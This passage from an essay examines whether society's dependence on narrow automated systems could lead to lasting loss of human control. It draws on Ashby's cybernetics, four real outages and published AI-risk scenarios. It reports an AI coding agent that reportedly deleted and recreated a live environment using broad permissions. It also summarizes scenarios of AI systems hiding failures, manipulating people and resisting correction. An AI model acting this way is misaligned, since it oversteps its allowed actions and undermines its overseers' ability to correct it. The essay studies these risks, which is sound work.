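where V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the logarithms of the numbers of outcomes, disturbances and responses, and K is the variety that buffers absorb. (This R stands for the regulator, not for recovery time.) With logarithms to base 2, eight disturbances count as 3 and two responses as 1, which leaves at least 2, or four outcomes. Suppose the stocks are large enough that each response now leads to the same outcome for two disturbances. Then K is 1 and the minimum falls to two outcomes. The staff could now handle up to four of the eight disturbances.

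The law can't tell a country how many skills to keep. Ashby says it owes nothing to experiment, because it concerns only how the entries in a table can be arranged. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it a limited tautology that people have mistaken for an empirical truth. A crude response may also work against many problems at once. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, increasing or decreasing the rate of its random movements. Handing everyone the same box of food at the nearest depot might similarly work against most of the eight disturbances.

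Still, the law explains why a fallback that worked in a drill under calm conditions might fail in a flood. It also matters whether people will use the responses they have. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. For example, a heater's settings may keep it from ever running at full power. Similarly, hauliers might own enough lorries and know every road, yet leave the lorries parked because their contracts forbid driving without a dispatch code.

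### Stopping, steering and holding power

People who can't stop a system may still be able to steer it. Ashby extends his game by adding a controller who chooses the regulator's target. If the regulator is perfect, the controller gets whatever outcome they choose, regardless of the disturbances. A good regulator therefore increases the control of whoever sets its target. The citizens of version 2 can't stop the programs but can still set their targets, while in version 3 nobody can do either.

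People can also lose these abilities in the opposite order. A firm may have an old payroll program that nobody understands well enough to change, but that the firm could replace in a weekend. The firm can't steer the program, but this hardly matters because it can stop the program. Losing both abilities is worst, and losing one may lead to losing the other. If engineers can't pause the food programs, they can't easily undo a change that goes wrong, so they may leave the settings alone until nobody remembers what the settings do.

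Steering also requires people to know what the system is doing. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. People can't check a fast computer's decisions one by one either. They can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, and that judgement may be unreliable if the firm installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct. The route planner might make up for a failing depot by sending lorries on ever longer journeys, and the staff might notice only when no lorries were left.

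Holding power is different again, because it requires the ability to exploit people's dependence. The firm in version 4 has that ability, and the programs don't. The firm's threat to withdraw the programs is stronger when structural dependence is greater. If the stocks will last 15 days and a replacement takes 40, the threat is strong, but if the stocks will last 60 days, the government can refuse and build a replacement before they run out.

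### The electricity objection

People already depend on an electrical grid they can't stop. Without it, a modern city would soon lose its water pumps, refrigerators and card payments, and it could not build another grid in time. Yet it would be odd to say electricity rules us. If structural dependence is so ordinary, it may seem a poor reason to worry about the food programs.

The objection is right that depending on a system is not the same as being ruled by it. But people still decide what to do with electricity, whereas the food programs make decisions that people used to make. The ordering and routing programs determine how much flour a bakery gets, and in version 3 they do so according to priorities that nobody alive chose.

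Bad decisions are also harder to notice than a power cut. Bainbridge argues that automatic systems should fail obviously, as a power grid does in a blackout. But if the programs slowly sent less food to one region, the people there might blame the harvest.

Decisions are also harder to replace than electricity. A hospital can run on a diesel generator because its machines work equally well on electricity from any source. To replace the ordering program, a country needs people who know what to order, but the program now does the work they would have learned from doing. The difference is one of degree, since electricity also displaced skills, such as lighting a town with gas.

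Some of the grid's decisions are automated too, so the comparison depends partly on who supervises them. Bainbridge quotes Bibby and colleagues, who observed that even highly automated power networks need people for "supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement". A country whose engineers still do this work can change how its grid runs, even though it can't turn the grid off, so it is in the position of version 2. If those engineers retired and nobody could replace them, the country would be in the position of version 3, and electricity would no longer be a reassuring example.

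## What failures of automated systems show about dependence

When an automated system fails, the people who rely on it find out how well they can manage without it. Public records of four failures are detailed enough to learn from: the US stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, a faulty security update in 2024, a cyberattack on an American food distributor in 2025, and an outage at Amazon's cloud business later that year.

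| Failure | Kind of system | What stopped | Time to recover | Who restored it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, May 2010 | Narrow trading programs | Orderly pricing of US shares and futures | About 20 minutes for most shares | An automatic pause, then traders; exchanges cancelled the worst trades |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | Not AI | More than 8 million Windows computers | Hours for many, about ten days for 99% | CrowdStrike withdrew the update; customers and partners repaired the machines |
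| UNFI cyberattack, June 2025 | Not AI, on the public accounts | Ordering, warehouse picking and shipping | Ten days for the main ordering platform, about three weeks for "more normalized" deliveries | UNFI's staff and outside experts, with manual work in the meantime |
| Amazon Web Services, December 2025 | General-purpose AI used as a coding agent; its role is disputed | One cost-tracking service in one region | 13 hours, according to press reports | Amazon, which has not said how |

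Only one of these cases involved general-purpose AI, so they provide little evidence about how AI behaves. They are more useful for understanding dependence, because a shop runs out of bread if its software fails to order it, whether or not that software is general-purpose AI.

### A selling program in a falling market

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). News of the European debt crisis had already unsettled the market. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion.

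The company used a program that kept its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

The rule was based on the assumption that a high volume of trading meant there were plenty of buyers, which the regulators' executive summary explains was a mistake. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly, bought many of the contracts and soon began to resell them. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. At the worst point, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, mostly among themselves, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. By then, the buy orders waiting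 in the E-Mini market had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software automatically stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price soon began to recover. The selling program carried on until about 2:51, by which time the price was rising.

Individual shares had a second crisis just as the futures were recovering. Many firms' trading programs had paused automatically because prices had moved too far, to give people time to assess the situation. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and their staff could keep up with only some of the shares. Others left the market. Sell orders then met "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that firms post only to satisfy a duty to quote something. Some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices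 were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later agreed with the industry's regulator to cancel more than 20,000 trades.

The people at these firms had the skill and authority to trade by hand, but many didn't trust what they were seeing. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, describes what traders told the SEC, where he was a senior adviser. They couldn't tell whether prices were really falling that fast or their data were wrong. They couldn't trade on wrong data, and they weren't sure they wanted to trade even if the data were right. Procter & Gamble shares were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. Berman wondered why the whole market could not find about $25 million to buy them at the 23% discount, given that they rose by more than 25% in the next five minutes.

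Accounts differ on how much the selling program contributed. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, pointed out that the order accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes, and that the program sold more than half of the contracts while the market was rising. Berman agreed that the program's sales did not closely track the price. But a second-by-second analysis by the CFTC found that the order had changed how other traders' programs behaved, an effect that took several minutes to spread. If that is right, nobody could have found the danger by testing the selling program alone. Testing one of Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs alone would also have missed the danger.

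Understanding the crash took far longer than recovering from it. The SEC needed three months to assemble the data on share orders. Before the investigation was finished, it approved a trial rule that paused trading in any share whose price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. People could therefore still change how the market worked, even though they had been unable to follow it during the crash.

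### An update that crashed eight million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent an update that made Windows computers crash. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the update 78 minutes later. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that by then the update had sent more than 8 million Windows systems into a loop of restarts.

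The update contained patterns for the software to compare with activity on the computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the patterns and the software. Patterns of a type introduced in February had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every pattern accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never looked for a value there. One of the patterns in the July update required a particular value in that field. The software tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

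This type of pattern had passed a stress test in March, and CrowdStrike had released four sets of patterns without trouble. The program that checked each new pattern didn't catch the error because it was also written for 21 values. The company's good record with these updates was therefore no evidence that the next one would be safe.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to the pattern updates, so a customer who delayed the main software could still receive the faulty patterns that morning. CrowdStrike has since started releasing patterns in stages too, and lets customers decide when and where to install them.

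Withdrawing the update protected computers that came online later, but it didn't repair those that had already crashed. Technicians had to start many of them in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) says that its staff worked around the clock with customers and partners to restore systems, and that many were back within hours. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows software was back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% was close to a full recovery. The figures only count computers running CrowdStrike's software again, so they don't show whether airlines or hospitals had caught up with their work.

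The product includes AI models, but CrowdStrike says the faulty patterns were separate from them. The case is also an odd example of dependence, because nobody needed the patterns. An airline that asked whether it could fly for a day without its security software might have correctly concluded that it could, but it would have overlooked the possibility that the software could take down its booking computers. A list of the systems a society can't do without should therefore include anything able to stop one of them, even if it does nothing essential itself.

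### A food distributor without its computers

United Natural Foods (UNFI) supplies about 30,000 shops and is the main distributor for Whole Foods, so its failure is the closest of the four to the food-supply case. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the company noticed unusual activity on its network on 5 June 2025 and shut the whole network down the following evening. The shutdown stopped ordering, shipping and the selection of goods in warehouses. By Monday 9 June, shelves for bread, yoghurt and ice cream were empty at a Whole Foods in Manhattan.

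Intruders had caused the emergency, but UNFI's managers chose to turn the systems off. Executives said this helped limit the breach and protect data, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025). So people have stopped the software behind a food supply, at short notice and at large scale, because they judged that leaving it on would be worse.

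UNFI (2025) said on 11 June that it was gradually restoring ordering and receiving. Two days later, it said that most of its distribution centres were shipping and receiving goods, with staff using "manual workarounds" where necessary. Distribution Strategy Group reports that the main ordering platform was back within ten days. On 26 June, UNFI said that its electronic ordering and invoicing were working and that deliveries were at "more normalized levels". The company later raised its sales forecast for the year slightly, despite the lost sales, according to Progressive Grocer's *UNFI Revises Fiscal 2025 Outlook Following Cyberattack*.

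UNFI estimated that it lost $350 million to $400 million in sales. Extra labour, spoiled food and the inefficiency of working by hand cost it another $20 million. The lost sales allow a rough estimate of how much it could still deliver during the disruption. The company expected sales of about $31.7 billion for the year, or $87 million a day, so it lost between four and five days' worth. If it lost all of those sales in the first ten days, it still sold 54% to 60% of its normal amount in that time. If the loss was spread over 20 days, it sold nearly 80%.

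Both estimates probably overstate what UNFI could do without its computers, because some systems came back during the period. They are also averages. A firm that delivers nothing for three days and nearly everything afterwards can have the same average as one that delivers 60% every day, but its customers run out of fresh food sooner.

Even so, a large distributor lost its main systems and was delivering food again within days. Its losses were also well below the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues begin to speak of bounded loss of control. This makes version 2 of the food-supply case, in which people cannot stop the programs without causing a famine, less worrying. But UNFI was one of several distributors. Its customers could look for other suppliers, shoppers could go to other shops, and the company could hire specialists whose own systems were working. If every distributor had lost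 its ordering software in the same week, much of that help would have been unavailable.

### An AI agent with an engineer's permissions

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and software to other companies. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that one AWS service had been down for 13 hours in mid-December. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and the tool had opted to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Reuters' summary of the report. The Decoder reported that the newspaper's account came from four people familiar with the matter.

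Amazon rejects this account and attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The *Financial Times* also reported a second outage involving AI tools, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

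The two accounts of the December outage are easier to reconcile than this exchange suggests. Amazon told reporters it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", as quoted by The Decoder, and so conceded that they were involved. The *Financial Times* article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. The permissions made the deletion possible, and the tool carried it out. Amazon is right that an engineer with those permissions could have done the same by hand, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have. One incident also can't settle whether AI tools make such mistakes more often, though Amazon says it has seen no evidence that they do.

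The case is a weak test of dependence because the service was minor and Amazon restored it the same day or the next. The company then required peer review for access to live systems, which shows that it could still change the conditions under which its tools worked.

### Advice, decisions and loss of skill

Amazon says that Kiro, by default, asks for authorisation before taking any action. An engineer who reads each request properly still makes the decisions, but the tool makes them if it has broader permissions or if the engineer approves everything. Whether a system is "only advisory" can therefore depend on a setting or a habit, and a test of the model's abilities would not measure either.

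This matters for food supplies and power grids. A program that forecasts tomorrow's demand leaves the decision to a buyer or a control-room engineer, while one that places the order or changes a power station's output does not. A company could report either as using AI. The four failures don't show how widely supply chains or grids now use either kind, and counts of users can't show it either. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Some might struggle without these systems, but many would barely notice. To measure dependence, somebody would have to find out which decisions take effect without human approval, how often people overrule the rest, and whether anyone has recently done the job without the software.

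People could come to depend even on AI that only gives advice if they lost the skill to work without it. The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

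Before the introduction of AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients before and after were different people, and something else may have changed at the centres during those months. The doctors were experienced, so the results don't show what happens to someone who trains with AI from the start. They also don't show whether the doctors had lost a skill or had only begun to look less carefully, a lapse they might correct within a day if the AI stopped working.

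If the effect is real, it appeared surprisingly quickly. But these doctors' adenoma detection rate was still most of what it had been before, and a health service could keep offering colonoscopies if its AI failed. The result supports Bainbridge's claim that people lose skills when machines do part of their work. It doesn't show that they lose those skills completely, or that a profession couldn't recover them.

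### When many users fail together

A hospital whose computer system fails can send patients to the next hospital, unless both have the same supplier. The CrowdStrike update removed that option for many organisations on the same morning. The *Financial Times* mentions a 15-hour outage at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 that took several customers' apps and websites offline, including OpenAI's ChatGPT. A firm that planned its deliveries with ChatGPT could have lost the service that day without being an Amazon customer. Finding out whether two firms are likely to fail together therefore requires knowing which companies their software suppliers depend on, as well as who those suppliers are.

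Stock trading was also concentrated. Berman found that 17 high-frequency trading firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the value of shares traded on the day of the flash crash, and a similar share on the days before and after. These firms ran their own strategies, and many other firms had set their own limits for pausing. Yet many of them pulled back within minutes of each other because they were all reacting to the same falling prices, which shows that systems from different suppliers can fail together if they respond to the same signal.

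More variety among the systems would not have helped on 6 May. Uniform rules for stopping can make a market safer, and according to Berman, the trouble that day was partly that firms' pauses began at different times and worked in different ways. He compared the result to a stadium where half the spectators stand and the rest sit, so that many can't see. The five-second pause in the futures market worked better because it applied to everyone at once. Uniform software that updates everywhere at once, however, makes failures larger, as it did with the CrowdStrike update, where a staged release would have limited the damage.

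These examples show that shared failures happen, but they don't measure how many food wholesalers or grid operators rely on the same few suppliers. In the invented country, the dependence became critical when adoption of the programs passed 55%. Making the equivalent calculation for a real country would require knowing which organizations use which programs, and which other suppliers their suppliers rely on.

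### What would count against recovery

People regained control in all four cases, usually within hours or days. None of the systems worked against them, and owners or regulators changed the rules afterwards. This is good evidence that these industries do not fit version 3, in which people can neither stop the programs nor change their targets.

These cases are weaker evidence that people could manage without automation. CrowdStrike's customers recovered by restoring their computers, not by learning to work on paper. The flash crash ended after one automatic system interrupted the others, and the traders who switched to manual work could cover only part of the market. Only UNFI had to do its essential work for days without its normal systems, and repairs were already under way. The cases therefore mostly show how quickly people can repair automated systems, which would help little in a failure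 that nobody knew how to repair.

These cases also overrepresent recovery, because official inquiries and company reports usually follow a sudden failure that has ended. If a country slowly lost the ability to change its delivery priorities, the shops would stay open and there might be no incident to investigate.

A better counterexample to this record than a long outage would be an operator that knew its system was doing serious harm but left it running because switching it off would do more harm. That would show the dependence described in version 2, especially if the operator had looked for a substitute and found none that could be ready in time. A long outage alone would not be enough, because a company might leave a service broken for months if repairs would cost more than the service earns.

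For version 3, people would also have to try to change what the system was doing and fail, even after bringing in outside specialists and having time to build a replacement. The cause would have to be lost knowledge or missing alternatives, not an owner who refused to cooperate. Investigators would also have to check that the system was narrow.

On 6 June, UNFI's managers decided that the company could cope with switching everything off. After every serious incident, investigators could ask whether the operator considered doing the same and, if it decided against it, what it expected a shutdown to cause.

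## Whether dependence on narrow systems can become permanent disempowerment

UNFI could switch off its network because its staff could still move some food by hand while specialists repaired the software. Several writers describe futures in which people could not regain control this way, even though no AI system had seized power. If their reasoning also held for narrow systems, a society could slip permanently into version 3 of the food-supply case, in which people can neither stop the programs nor change their targets. But most of these writers have in mind systems far more capable than the five food programs, and their arguments often depend on that extra ability.

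### Getting what people can measure

The first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a slow catastrophe. Christiano doubts that catastrophe will look like a malicious machine suddenly overpowering its makers. His scenario starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that aren't. For example, a campaign can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies for any goal with a quick, clear score.

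People give AI systems proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. Companies pursue profit as a proxy for serving customers, and police forces try to reduce complaints as a proxy for safety. At first this works, and people correct the proxies that go wrong. Later the world becomes too complex for people to work out the corrections, so they hand that task to AI systems too, and those systems pursue proxies of their own. Police software might then reduce complaints by hiding failures and intimidating the people who complain. People really would be getting richer for a while, and there might be no moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

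The early steps don't need a general system. If the country in the food-supply case set its ordering program to minimise complaints about empty shelves, the program might learn to favour the districts that complain most and neglect the ones that have given up complaining. It would need only data on deliveries and complaints.

The later steps need much more capability, because in them Christiano's systems manipulate citizens, capture regulators and tell convincing stories about where the world is going. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, compares how narrower and more general systems would resist correction. A police program that had to minimise complaints by the end of each day might offer better protection to people who didn't complain, but it wouldn't run a long campaign to convince the public that complaining is useless. A more general system might divide its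 opponents, cut funding for research on better systems, or undermine the leaders of a reform movement. Clarke thinks our prospects are better if the systems are narrow.

Clarke also points out that AI doesn't directly cause human extinction in this part of Christiano's story. The story is an existential catastrophe only if the world gets stuck in its bad state, and Christiano's essay gives fairly little explanation of why it would.

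### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is the main cause. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines software that combines language processing with planning, can advise managers, and soon does most of their job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every company adopts it.

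The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other. Some mine materials, others build, and others use robots to make almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that no longer needs outside suppliers. Consumers get many cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people are sure that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

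Critch then varies the story so that engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate instead of disappearing, but the ending stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. For example, when a group of friends walks to a restaurant, different people take the lead along the way, and if one wanders off, the others keep going. In the production web, the process is competition to produce more. Stopping one company would achieve little, because another would take its place.

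Competition alone doesn't explain the ending, though. A company whose software faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fully, produce just as cheaply and give them the profits. So the ending also requires software with the wrong objectives, or harms to people outside the company, such as pollution. Critch's story includes wrong objectives, because the companies' real objectives are opaque products of their training.

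The production web also requires highly capable software that can resolve conflicts among staff, negotiate deals, write new software and upgrade itself. No single program has to do all of this, but a collection of programs that can do it together is general in the sense that matters for taking over. The five food programs could at most be part of such a web. They might sell every farm's harvest to the highest bidder, but they couldn't guard a factory or design a new one.

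### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote, choose what to buy and protest, and partly because these institutions need people. Firms need workers and paying customers, states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create and spread its ideas. An institution that depends on people has a reason to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

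If AI systems could do nearly all of this better or more cheaply, that reason would weaken. A state that got its money from automated firms and its security from automated weapons could more easily ignore its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments can rely less on taxpayers. Losses of influence could also reinforce one another. Rich automated firms could lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-generated media could make those laws popular. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence "even without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities".

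Chin and colleagues summarise the argument as saying that disempowerment may be relative or absolute. It is relative if AI systems gain influence so fast that the human share shrinks, even though people can do as much as before, and absolute if people can do less than before. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how absolute disempowerment could happen. AI becomes capable enough for widespread use and displaces people from paid work, so they can no longer afford what they need to survive.

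Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI eventually becomes able to replace people in almost every role, so their argument isn't about narrow systems, even though it involves no sudden advance. If AI could replace people in only half of roles, firms and states would still need people for the other half.

### Which jobs narrow systems would leave to people

Many narrow systems might together do what Kulveit and colleagues expect more general systems to do. The table gives rough judgements, not measurements, of how much of this they could do.

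| What gives people influence | What narrow systems could take over | What would probably stay human |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Ordering, routing, picking, payments and other regular tasks | Irregular repairs, new kinds of work, deciding what to automate |
| Military and police service | Surveillance, target recognition, patrols | Command, investigations, responding to new tactics |
| Public administration | Benefit payments, tax checks, licences | Disputed cases, new policies, negotiations |
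| Culture | Recommending and imitating what is already popular | Persuading people of something new, starting movements |

The jobs in the last column all involve situations that nobody foresaw when the software was written. A developer can build a narrow program for a new job, but only after somebody has noticed that the job exists and described it. The economy therefore still needs people unless an AI system does this for any job that comes up, and such a system would be general.

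So few people might not be enough to protect everyone else. Suppose a country has ten million workers and narrow systems take over 99.9% of their jobs. The remaining 10,000 could stop the country by going on strike, so they would have enormous bargaining power. The other 9,990,000 would have almost none, unless they could win it through votes or protests. Narrow automation could therefore leave the state still needing some people, but not most of them. The likely result is rule by a small human elite. That might be dreadful, but it is closer to version 4, where a firm uses the programs to get its way, than to version 3.

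The narrow systems might also not stay narrow. In a comment on Clarke's post, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that anyone who wants economic, political or military gains has a strong incentive to build systems that can plan far ahead in open-ended situations. If she is right, an economy of purely narrow systems may be only a stage on the way to the one that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People's dependence on narrow systems during that stage would still matter, because it would leave them with fewer alternatives when a general system arrived.

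### Damage that accumulates

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives the account that assumes the least general AI. Her article *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates *decisive* risks from *accumulative* ones. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, as when a superintelligence overpowers humanity. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken economic and political institutions until they can't withstand a shock they would once have survived. She illustrates this with a "perfect storm" of manipulation, security threats, surveillance, lost trust, economic instability and rights violations.

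Narrow systems can contribute to all of these. A recommendation program can spread lies without understanding them, and software that can only recognize faces helps a government watch its critics. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling* also treats the systems' competence as variable in this type of risk, because the danger comes from the interactions among many systems and how deeply society depends on them.

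The difficulty is with the last step, from collapse to existential catastrophe. Weak institutions and a bad shock could easily produce a terrible decade, but an existential catastrophe would have to kill everyone or leave the survivors unable ever to recover. Adding more harms to the list doesn't show that this would happen. Accumulating harms explain well how a society becomes fragile and likely to collapse, but not why the collapse would be permanent.

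### Narrow AI as one cause among several

A more modest position is that narrow AI can be worth worrying about even if it doesn't cause a catastrophe by itself. Liu, Lauta and Maas take this position in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018). They argue that existential risk researchers concentrate too much on *hazards*, such as an asteroid or a hostile AI, and too little on *vulnerabilities* and *exposure*. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in societies and their technology that make a hazard more harmful, and exposure is how a hazard comes into contact with those weaknesses.

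In the food-supply case, the hazard could be a flood that destroys the main data centre. The vulnerability is that nobody can deliver enough food without the programs, and the exposure is how many people get their food through them. Protecting the data centre would reduce the hazard, training a manual crew would reduce the vulnerability, and giving some regions a separate system would reduce the exposure. Someone who looked only for hazards might never examine the programs, because they don't threaten anybody. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen report that Liu and colleagues also give examples of narrow AI that could be enough to pose an existential risk.

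AI can increase a danger that already exists. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, for example, describe how a perceived AI race could lead to armed conflict. In 2017 China published a plan to become a leading power in AI, and a US national security commission later warned that America's technological lead was under threat. Governments that conclude they are in a race may stop cooperating even on problems that have nothing to do with AI. They may also spend more on autonomous weapons and less on preventing pandemics. In their scenario, the rivalry resembles a cold war after some years, and a minor clash is more likely to turn into a major one, perhaps with nuclear or biological weapons.

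The AI in this chain of events doesn't have to work well. But the chain is long, and a long chain is usually improbable even when every step is believable. If each of four steps had a 30% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. AI would be responsible for only part of that risk, since rival states can fight without it. Adding a fraction of a percentage point to the probability of an existential catastrophe would still be serious, but it wouldn't mean that dependence on narrow systems had permanently disempowered anybody.

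### Why people would not simply rebuild

Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only once people have no realistic means of regaining their influence, and they stress that each step towards that point needs its own evidence. The last step is the hardest to explain for narrow systems, because the food programs don't adapt to block anyone who tries to replace them.

To see how hard this is, suppose the citizens of version 3 have some chance each decade of building a working replacement.

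| Chance of success per decade | Chance that they are still stuck after 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every decade | 35% | 0.5% |
| 1% every decade | 90% | 61% |
| 10% at first, halving every decade | 81% | 81% |

If the chance of getting out stays constant, however small, people eventually get out. They may stay stuck for ever only if the chance keeps shrinking towards zero fast enough, as in the last row. So disempowerment can be permanent only if replacing the system keeps getting harder for as long as people keep trying, however hard it is at the start.

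Loss of skill could keep people dependent on narrow systems for a while. If these systems ran food distribution for 50 years, nobody would remember how the old wholesalers worked. But people would not forget everything about feeding themselves. They would still have farms, roads and books on logistics, and could test a new distribution system in one town before trying it in the next.

Clarke considers five things that could keep Christiano's world stuck: competition, lobbying by people who benefit, honest disagreement about whether anything is wrong, dependence with loss of skill, and opposition from the AI systems themselves. He presents dependence as a possible cause of permanence, but he also asks why people wouldn't eventually accept retraining and some disruption. He answers that the AI systems would oppose them. The researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, also names dependence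 and opposition as his main reasons to expect that the world would get stuck. Of these two reasons, only dependence would apply to five programs that can't oppose anyone.

### Who looks after the programs

Another problem with Version 3 is that software doesn't run for centuries by itself. Servers wear out, farmers switch crops, and new roads replace old ones. A program that can't adapt to these changes will make more and more mistakes, until they become obvious or it stops working.

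People or machines therefore have to maintain it. If people do, they must learn how the programs connect to the warehouses and what happens when a part changes. They may not understand the settings at first, but they are well placed to work them out, or at least to build a replacement beside the old system. If machines do all the maintenance, including unplanned repairs, they need much broader abilities than the food programs have. So it is hard to see how version 3 could last for centuries while every system in it stayed narrow, though it could last for decades, long enough to harm a great many people.

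Maintenance might still be split so finely that nobody learned how the whole system worked. One firm could replace servers, another could update maps, and neither could change a delivery target. But the firms would have the knowledge between them, and a government could order them to share it.

### Collapse before recovery

People might not be able to rebuild in time. If the programs stopped and the country's food stocks lasted 15 days, a replacement that took 40 days would come too late for many. On a world scale, the resulting famine could kill billions, possibly including the engineers needed to rebuild.

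But the collapse would also end the dependence. The survivors would be the people who had found food some other way, and nothing would force them to restart the programs. Sienicki and Sienicki note that human populations are spread out and live in different circumstances, so anyone arguing that humanity would go extinct has to explain why adaptation would fail everywhere. Survivors would need only enough capacity for a viable future, not today's institutions and technology.

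The second part of Christiano's essay describes a similar collapse. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster makes a few automated systems fail, and the failures spread. People can't recover because some of the systems seek influence and are probably too sophisticated to get rid of afterwards. Christiano says this distinguishes his scenario from an ordinary accident. The food programs wouldn't compete with the survivors, so a collapse they caused would be an ordinary accident in this sense, though possibly the worst in history.

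Another event, such as a nuclear war over the remaining food, could still make the disempowerment permanent. Narrow AI would then be a risk factor for the catastrophe, but the war would be the reason people never recovered.

### Competition that punishes whoever withdraws

A country that gave up its programs might have to pay more for food and employ more people to move it. Christiano expects states that slow down automation to fall behind economically and militarily. In one of Critch's stories, countries with strict rules on automated companies either relax the rules or lose importance, and governments can't shut the companies down without fighting a civil war against the people who depend on them.

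Unlike the food programs, competition works against each attempt to withdraw, because rivals can take the customers or territory of whoever withdraws. It can also last a very long time. Clarke's example is the agricultural revolution, which arguably left people less healthy for thousands of years. Farming communities had more people, so they could drive out or absorb those who still hunted and gathered. After some generations, the farmers had also lost many of the old skills, and hunting and gathering couldn't have fed their larger populations.

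Agriculture is a good precedent for people being unable to stop using a technology, but not for version 3, because farmers could still decide what to plant. If anything, it resembles a version 2 that has lasted for ten thousand years. Clarke makes a similar point with a thought experiment about electricity. He expects that if researchers found that using electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would look for ways to modify the network but probably wouldn't give it up.

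Competition may even help people escape from version 3. A country that can't tell its warehouses to stock up before a war is weaker than a neighbour that can, and a wholesaler that can't change its suppliers will lose money when prices shift. Both have a strong reason to regain control of their targets, though not to give up automation. So competition could make dependence permanent while leaving fewer systems that nobody can steer. Its effect would be worse if the most competitive settings were harmful to people. A country could then change its targets but would suffer for doing so, which is closer to Critch's worry.

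### Owners and states that defend the arrangement

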